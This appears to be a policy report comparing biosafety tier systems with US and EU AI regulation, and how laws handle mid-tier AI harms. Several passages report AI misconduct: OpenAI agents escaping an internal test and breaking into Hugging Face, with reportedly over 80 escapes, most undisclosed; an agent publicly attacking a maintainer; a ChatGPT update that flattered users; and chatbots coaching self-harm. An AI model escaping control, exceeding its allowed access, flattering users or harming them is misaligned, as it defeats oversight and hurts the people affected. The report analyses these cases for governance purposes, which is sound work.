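The federal government fixed the anthrax problem in several steps. GAO records that the select agent program defined inactivation in early 2017, wrote enforcement criteria that September, and added "inactivation failure" to its incident form in November. The 2020 biosafety manual then advised laboratories on recording the inactivated material they ship. These changes made failures easier to count, but laboratories still validate their own methods. The state AI laws have no equivalent category for a safeguard that failed without hurting anyone, so they would probably not have required Anthropic to report the gap in its classifiers.

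### Thresholds that decay

Biosafety offers little guidance on thresholds that go out of date quickly, although this may be the most serious tier-boundary failure for AI. A microbe's danger usually changes slowly, and NIH's guidelines lasted 50 years before the agency proposed to replace them. California's compute threshold ran into trouble within 15 months, when Kaplan revealed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it.

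A forum post, backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since clarified that Kaplan's figure includes later stages of training, which California's law also counts. One reply points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the threshold. If they are, the law still covers the models that matter most today, but how long that lasts depends on how soon models below the threshold match them.

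More efficient training is one way a model with frontier abilities can end up below the threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four other techniques that could give a model such abilities with less training compute: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and letting the model compute for longer when it answers.

Wang and colleagues describe how seed producers responded when the EU tied its rules on genetically modified crops to recombinant DNA. The producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce similar traits, possibly with equal or greater risk. In contrast, there is no public evidence that Anthropic kept its models below 10^26 operations of training compute to avoid the law, and saving money would be reason enough.

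California's legislators gave up the quickest way to correct a tier boundary. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, and replaced it with a yearly report to the legislature. The amendments also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage.

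A threshold could instead move with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This would catch an efficient model, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify. Models would also fall outside the definition as the frontier advances, even though a model that could help with a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028. The definition excludes narrow but dangerous systems, such as specialised biology models, and the paper suggests that regulators could add separate thresholds for those.

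In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as another measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and companies could agree not to pass a given level until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss.

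### Differences between pathogens and AI models

People can copy and modify AI models after release. Microbes also multiply, but growing and altering them takes a laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the first stage of training. A tier assigned at release therefore describes only one version of the model. Responsibility is also harder to assign because, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody can cleanly separate the original developer's contribution from another company's fine-tuning.

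A laboratory that orders plague bacteria knows what it is getting, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after they have built it, and sometimes after they have released it. A model's risk can also rise without any change to the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates AI protein-design tools as a moderate risk, but as a leading concern when the user can also have the designs made. This is a reason to review a model's tier after release, much as a laboratory is supposed to revisit its risk assessment during an experiment.

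Biosafety rules are easiest to impose as a condition of research funding. That approach is of little use for frontier AI, because private companies do most of the work and have no research grants to lose. Legislators have to pass statutes instead, which takes longer and gives the companies a chance to lobby, but a statute can cover everyone.

Finally, AI has too many users for the kind of background checks the FBI runs on everyone who works with select agents. Such checks are feasible only for the most dangerous models, such as Mythos. For all other models, the safeguards have to be in the product, so a misplaced boundary affects the public directly.

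### Tiers that are too broad

The 2025 order on gain-of-function research shows the opposite failure, since it held up so much work on tuberculosis. Some biology researchers have had a similar experience with AI. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models respond to biology questions, warns that broad safety filters may block legitimate scientific queries. It also says that existing tests are often too small or narrow to cover both dangerous and harmless topics well, so companies may not know how much useful work their filters prevent.

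The EU's compute threshold could also become too broad. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Kaplan's figures suggest that the number may be lower, because the forecast assumes that training runs will keep growing. Still, the threshold could cover dozens of ordinary models and miss a dangerous one trained with less compute.

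Wang and colleagues give climate modelling as an example of harmless work that a compute threshold could catch. That objection would be fair against a rule based on computing alone, but not against the US state laws or the EU's systemic-risk rules, which apply only to general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues would accept technical triggers as a last resort, when the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, rules on uses are impractical, and the benefits outweigh the harm.

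The state frontier laws are unlikely to be too broad, since they cover few models and mostly require paperwork. California's new recommendations are more likely to be too broad. The governor's office describes baseline standards for "all AI developers", which would heavily burden a small company with a harmless product unless the duties increased with risk.

### A proposal for pathogen data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a tier system that tries to avoid several of these failures. It would control new biological data before AI developers could train on it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good data takes money and expertise to produce, while AI is becoming easier to obtain. Leaving viral data out of training made two biology models worse at tasks involving viruses.

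The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, which have nothing in common with the laboratory levels except the name:

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed and logged |
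| 2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Researchers prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What makes variants more dangerous than natural strains, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their software to the data in a secure computing environment, and only outputs that had passed a check could leave. Dugway lacked this sort of check on outgoing material.

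Bloomfield and colleagues base the design on objections to earlier rules. They think dual-use policies were wrong to ask scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", because such vague tests lead to different answers in similar cases. They want rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. They also object to leaving oversight to funders and the institutions they fund, so they propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and revisit them regularly. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind every scientist, since privately funded work can be just as dangerous as work on an NIH grant.

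To avoid restricting too much, the proposal would leave most data alone and lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak. It also calls for Congress to pay for a shared secure platform, since small laboratories could not afford their own.

The draft does not yet meet its own standard for clarity. It defines each restricted level by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system, a phrase it criticises in the dual-use policies. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary and expect the board to turn them into objective rules, but writing those rules is the hard part. Researchers would still classify their own data first, though an institutional or regional committee would review their decisions and the board would handle the more worrying experiments.

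The levels could also go out of date. They assume that data on what viruses do is more dangerous than genetic sequences alone, but the paper acknowledges that some models already predict from sequences how well a virus will spread or survive. The scheme would not cover existing data, and it would need other countries to adopt similar rules. If Congress did not act, the proposal would have NIH start on its own, which would probably bring back the gap for scientists who take no NIH money.

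### How far the evidence goes

The biosafety failures are well documented. Auditors examined the Wuhan grant, the Army investigated Dugway, and GAO searched the select agent program's records. These sources show how particular boundaries failed, but not how often boundaries fail, because nobody counts the cases in which a tier worked.

Nobody has measured how safe laboratories would have been without tiers. US laboratories have used the four levels since the 1980s, which leaves no comparable group without them. Laboratory infections may have become rarer since the 1950s, but equipment, vaccines and treatments also improved. Canada's broader licensing and WHO's move away from fixed levels in 2020 might offer a comparison if researchers could collect consistent accident figures across countries.

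The evidence on AI covers a much shorter period, since the oldest company policy dates from 2023. The pairings above are rated strong because the rules have similar structures and already produce similar disputes. These ratings are not evidence that AI tiers will fail as often as biosafety tiers did, or that the failures will do as much damage.

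## Would a two-track regime leave mid-tier harms ungoverned?

A two-track regime would leave few mid-tier harms ungoverned, if "ungoverned" means that no rule applies and nobody has the power to act. Some law already applies to almost any serious harm that AI causes. Fraud is a crime, employers may not discriminate, and companies can be sued over careless products. But many mid-tier harms would be governed only after people had been hurt, because nobody would have to check the product in advance or report early signs of trouble.

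Regulating harm after it occurs works well when a court can repair the damage, for example by awarding a wrongly rejected job applicant money or even the job. It works badly when the victim has died or whoever caused the harm has disappeared.

Five harms illustrate the difference: the break-in at Hugging Face, chatbots linked to self-harm, sexual deepfakes, AI-assisted fraud and automated hiring. The same four questions apply to each: who must check the product before release, who must report a problem, who can stop it, and who pays.

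### The break-in and California's lawsuit

OpenAI did not need outside approval for the internal test from which its agents escaped in July 2026, and a California official said the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that the New York and Illinois laws arguably would not have required a report either, because all three states define a reportable incident identically.

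The break-in is a hard case for Google's principle that anything illegal without AI is illegal with it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that did the same would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But that law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and there is no public evidence that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there may be no one to prosecute under it. Google lists "how to determine intent and assign responsibility" among the questions that AI raises for established law, but does not answer it.

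Civil law can reach the company even when no criminal has been identified. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also wants a court to treat the company's conduct as a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

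OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing, and that the company had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, a general law was enough to obtain information that California's AI law had not. But the investigation may have depended on the companies' own disclosure. Bonta announced it in September, after both companies had made the break-in public, and it is unclear how the state would have learned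 of the break-in if they had kept quiet.

The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, for example, the penalties would come to $400,000. A judge could count many more violations if the company misled many people. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost the company far more.

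Google's proposed split would put the break-in on the catastrophic track because its test for frontier models includes the ability to assist cyberattacks. But companies would attest to their precautions before releasing a model, and these agents attacked during an internal test. A yearly audit might discover weak containment, but possibly months after an attack.

### Chatbots linked to self-harm

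State legislatures have been most active in regulating chatbots. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. Users injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In September 2026, California added another package of child-safety laws that covers AI chatbots, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

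These laws make companies prepare for a crisis, but SB 243 and the New York law do not require an outsider to check whether the preparations work.

By November at least eight states were also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Boone, alleging that the chatbot had given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will continue to improve the model. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

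So the states have legal theories, but proof is harder. A lawyer has to connect a death to particular conversations, and the person may have been in danger before the first message. Even a successful case compensates one family and may take years, by which time the company may have replaced the model several times.

Google supports federal rules on emotional dependency and self-harm, and it accepts in its paper that child-safety regulation should include reporting requirements for "specific features of concern". For these harms, Google's everyday track would therefore add duties before anyone is hurt, mostly for products that children use.

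### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

The people who make deepfakes or commit fraud are often anonymous, so a victim may have a strong legal claim and nobody to sue.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. California also lets victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them.

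The federal act covers publishing the images, not the tools that make them. In one case, thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of others without their consent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they made about 6,700 an hour at the peak. At that rate, users would make more than 320,000 images in the 48 hours allowed for removal. The peak probably did not last that long, but the calculation shows why removal on request cannot keep up with a poorly safeguarded tool. Victims also have to find the images before they can request removal.

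The EU's new ban covers image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. Google supports watermarks and a national standard against unauthorised "digital replicas" of people's voices and likenesses. A watermark can prove that an image is fake, but a sexual image can humiliate the person it depicts even when everybody knows it is fake.

Fraud fits Google's principle best, because wire fraud is a federal crime whatever tool the criminal uses. But if AI lets one gang do the work of a hundred, each prosecutor faces more cases under the same law. Banks must send the government confidential reports of suspicious transactions, but no general federal rule requires an AI developer to report that criminals are using its model. Victims usually bear the loss, because federal law generally makes banks refund transfers that a customer did not authorise, but not payments that a criminal tricked the customer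 into sending.

Google's list of federal priorities does not include fraud, so its split would leave this harm almost entirely to police and prosecutors.

### Automated hiring decisions

Under the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hiring practice can be illegal even if the employer did not mean to discriminate, if it disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex and the employer cannot justify it as related to the job. This rule suits software well because a biased program leaves a statistical pattern even if nobody intended the bias. But applicants rarely see the pattern. An April 2025 executive order also told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, though applicants and states can still sue.

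Before an employer in New York City can rely heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates, an independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must have published a summary of the results. Employers judge for themselves whether their software plays a large enough role for the rule to apply. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in such decisions.

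Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further by requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state has since replaced it. The law firm Proskauer reports that in August 2026 the attorney general proposed rules to "clarify and implement" the current law. Proskauer expects the law to affect organisations that use AI tools but had thought most state AI laws were irrelevant to them. The final rules will partly determine how heavy the duties are in practice.

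Google endorses "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions" but does not say who would enforce it. The EU classifies hiring software as high-risk, but the resulting duties do not apply until December 2027.

### The answers under both regimes

The answers under US law in December 2026 are roughly these:

| Harm | Who must check in advance | Who must report | Who can stop it | Who pays |
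|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | The company, under its own safety framework | Probably nobody | A court, if California wins | Hugging Face bears its own costs unless it recovers them from OpenAI |
| Chatbots and self-harm | The company, which needs a crisis protocol in California and New York | The company, once a year in California from July 2027 | Attorneys general and courts | The company, if a state or family wins |
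| Sexual deepfakes | Nobody | Platforms, for images of children | Platforms, prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | The maker or sharer, if the victim can find them |
| AI-assisted fraud | Nobody | Banks, for suspicious transactions | Police, prosecutors and banks | Usually the victim |
| Automated hiring | An outside auditor in New York City, but usually nobody elsewhere | Employers in New York City, who publish audit results | Courts and civil rights agencies | The employer, if an applicant wins |

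Google's split would change some of them:

| Harm | Who must check in advance | Who must report | Who can stop it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | The company, plus a yearly auditor | The company, though Google does not define a reportable incident | The industry-funded regulator, but with no stated power over internal tests | No change |
| Chatbots and self-harm | The company, under federal rules | The company, on features of concern | A federal enforcer that Google does not name | No change |
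| Sexual deepfakes | The company, which must add watermarks | No change | No change, apart from a national standard on digital replicas | No change |
| AI-assisted fraud | No change, apart from watermarks | No change | No change | No change |
| Automated hiring | No change, apart from general support for human oversight | No change | No change | No change |

None of the five harms is ungoverned, though fraud comes closest to being ungoverned for AI developers. Only New York City's hiring rule requires an outsider to examine a product in advance, and that rule comes from a city council, not from either track of a national regime. The last column of the second table is the same in every row because Google proposes no new rules on liability or compensation.

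### Forty small incidents and one large one

A threshold applied to each incident separately can miss a great deal of harm. Suppose AI contributes to 40 incidents a year and each kills five people. That is 200 deaths a year, but no single incident comes near the state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An incident that kills 60 people once every ten years would pass the threshold, though it averages six deaths a year.

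| Invented example | Deaths per incident | Average deaths per year | Deaths in ten years | Passes the casualty threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 incidents a year | 5 | 200 | 2,000 | No |
| One incident a decade | 60 | 6 | 60 | Yes |

This sum does not count against a catastrophic track, because the track's main purpose is to prevent disasters that kill far more than 60 people. If an attack that would kill a million people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, it would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, five times the 200 from small incidents. A legislature could reasonably spend more on preventing that attack, but that would not justify giving the 200 deaths less attention than the six.

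Nobody knows the real figures for AI, partly because companies do not have to report most small incidents.

### What happened when researchers tested the criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out which AI incidents a reporting system would detect. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention, drawing on AI law and on rules in public health, finance, aviation and other fields. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what an official would have done with the evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as how many countries were affected, to see when the answer changed.

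| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' use of an AI coding tool; the Grok deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a cluster of Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted for AI models to train on |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
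| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part; military targeting systems, which the criteria treated as out of scope; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria caught the deepfakes and the psychological harm only because one of them lets officials assess related incidents together. One at a time, the images and conversations would have seemed too minor. Existing laws do not generally combine incidents like this, and Gomez and colleagues identify four features of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 that would cause officials to miss cases:

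- Most triggers wait for confirmed harm, although a developer may see a dangerous event, such as the theft of model weights, and never learn what the thieves did with them.
- Officials assess incidents individually, so small harms with a common cause do not add up.
- Some EU thresholds, such as "serious harm to a person's health", are too vague for a developer to test, while California's are clear but leave out moderate harm. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both of California's numbers.
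- The rules look for events, but some harms are continuous and have no moment at which they begin.

Chatbots are the main example of a continuous harm. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Separately, about 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Neither figure counts people ChatGPT harmed, since many may have been ill already. Still, a system built for single incidents has no good way to handle such figures, because it would alert officials either constantly or never, depending on whether the condition counts as an incident.

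Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would first agree on what to count. They would then measure it continuously and report when the rate rose abnormally. For example, if 0.07% were the normal rate for signs of psychosis or mania, a company might have to report a rate above 0.09% that lasted two weeks. (Those trigger figures are invented.)

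This would suit chatbots better than any existing law, but it has a flaw that the study does not dwell on. A tolerance treats the current level as normal, so it would not flag a level that is already too high. A regulator would need to judge the baseline as well as changes in it. Recorded rates could also rise because a company got better at spotting users in distress, which would punish careful companies.

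The study also covers only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. Its criteria normally require harm at the fourth of five severity levels in at least one category. The deepfakes and the psychological harm did not reach that level in any category, so the study escalated them based on a judgement about the combined harm, for which the scale has no method. The ten cases tested the study's own criteria, and its conclusions about the EU and California come from reading their laws in the light of that test.

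### Gradual harm, existing law and the courts

The journalism scholar Gregory Gondwe thinks the main effect of Google's split is to decide which harms lawmakers notice. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), he argues that most existing law is designed for harms with a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible institution. But AI can spread harm across many small decisions by several companies, and by the time anyone sees the pattern, the technology may be hard to remove.

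Gondwe gives the example of a workplace where software ranks applicants, assigns shifts, monitors performance and recommends dismissals. Together these decisions change who has power and who can challenge it, even though each may look minor. In another example, a local newspaper loses readers and advertising because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting without clearly copying any one article.

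Google's answer, written before Gondwe's article, is that existing law already applies to AI and that legislators can amend it where necessary. This works better for hiring software than for the newspaper. Discrimination claims can already rest on patterns, so harm from hiring software is easier to detect under existing law than Gondwe implies. But no law guarantees a newspaper its readers, so the rule that anything illegal without AI is illegal with it does not help the newspaper. Google could fairly reply that losing readers to a more convenient product is competition. Whether to protect local news is a political choice that existing law and risk tiers do not settle.

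The principle also does not account for scale. Legislators have tolerated some conduct because it was rare or difficult, and AI can make it easy. Before image generators, faking a convincing sexual photograph took skill, so a law that left each victim to pursue the culprit was less obviously inadequate.

A stronger defence of the everyday track is that courts and attorneys general can manage without new rules. General laws have no compute threshold, apply to large and small companies, and require no paperwork for harmless products. Investigators can demand documents, as California did from OpenAI, and attorneys general can work together. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded more transparency from OpenAI after the break-in, according to the office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

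This defence makes a good case that enforcers have the power to act, but a weak one that they have the information they need. An attorney general has to hear about a problem before investigating it. California requires companies to tell people about data breaches, but KQED points out that no comparable rule makes AI developers tell the public when a model escapes. Courts also need someone to bring a case, and the federal retreat from disparate-impact cases shows how quickly an enforcer's priorities can change. The lawsuits against OpenAI are therefore convincing evidence that these harms are not ungoverned, but much weaker evidence that existing law is enough.

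### Requiring reports below the level that triggers controls

A law can require companies to report incidents much smaller than those that would justify strict safeguards, and Arnold and Llerena make a good case for doing so. At present, a company may have to establish that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk rose before it must report, even though the purpose of reporting is to find out such things. They would ask for reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security.

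The extra cost should be modest, because existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would still limit more demanding disclosures to today's narrow categories. Companies could combine and anonymise less urgent incidents in periodic reports.

California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. Too many trivial reports would overwhelm a small office, but OpenAI's 80 or so incidents would be manageable, since the select agent program handled 273 reports of releases in 2024. The office would also need staff who could interpret the reports and permission to pass them on. Some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of models, so a national security warning could stay in a state agency that cannot act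 on it.

This is the most useful fix for the break-in and probably the cheapest. It would not stop anything by itself, but attorneys general would learn of problems before the press reported them.

### Adding up smaller harms

A cumulative trigger would count related incidents together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to do this for computer incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues explain that its measures of seriousness include effects on more than 100,000 clients and losses above €100,000. A fraud that took $300 from each of a million people would far exceed both thresholds.

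In the invented example of 40 incidents a year, the death toll would pass 50 at the eleventh incident, about 100 days into the year if the incidents were evenly spaced. A regulator who acted promptly might then prevent some of the 145 deaths from the remaining 29 incidents.

The result depends on how the law groups incidents. If four developers were each responsible for ten of the 40, each would reach exactly 50 deaths and none would exceed 50. Grouping by type of failure would avoid this, but it could make one company answer for its competitors' mistakes. A sensible compromise would be to group by type of failure when deciding whether to investigate, and by company when deciding whom to penalise.

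### Moving a case to stricter rules

Google's split has no procedure for a harm that turns out to be worse than legislators expected. An escalation rule could let an attorney general or consumer agency refer a product for closer review when reports or a breached tolerance threshold suggested a growing problem. The company would get a hearing, and the decision would expire unless the agency renewed it.

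The grounds for referral should be in writing, to avoid the uneven enforcement that GAO found in the select agent program.

Moving a case to the frontier regulator would often be a mistake, though. Its experts would know about weapons and cyberattacks but would not be qualified to judge whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent. It would usually be better to leave the case with the agency that understands the harm and apply stricter duties, such as outside testing before the next update.

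### Institutional review for everyday products

Institutional biosafety committees review much mid-level laboratory work before it starts. A similar committee, with some members from outside the company and the power to delay a release, could review new companion chatbots or hiring tools and major updates to them. It would suit gradual harms, because members could ask about emotional dependency or unfair scoring before there was any incident to report.

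In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, despite some expert testers' doubts. Such a committee might have helped by insisting on more testing, but it might also have deferred to the good results from other tests, as the company did.

Committee members who work for the company share its interest in a quick release, and two companies' committees might judge the same product differently. Biosafety committees have the same weaknesses. Chatbot companies also have no NIH grants to lose, so legislators would have to require the committees by statute and give an outside body the power to check their decisions. California has taken a step towards outside checks with SB 813, a framework for independent assessments described in the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

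The number of users would be a better trigger for regulation than training compute, since a modest model with 50 million lonely users could do more harm over time than a frontier model with a thousand. This trigger would also exempt start-ups until their products became popular.

Committee review would do little about fraud, because criminals can switch to a product whose maker has no committee or run a downloadable model themselves. Requiring large AI developers to share evidence of fraud with banks and police would help more.
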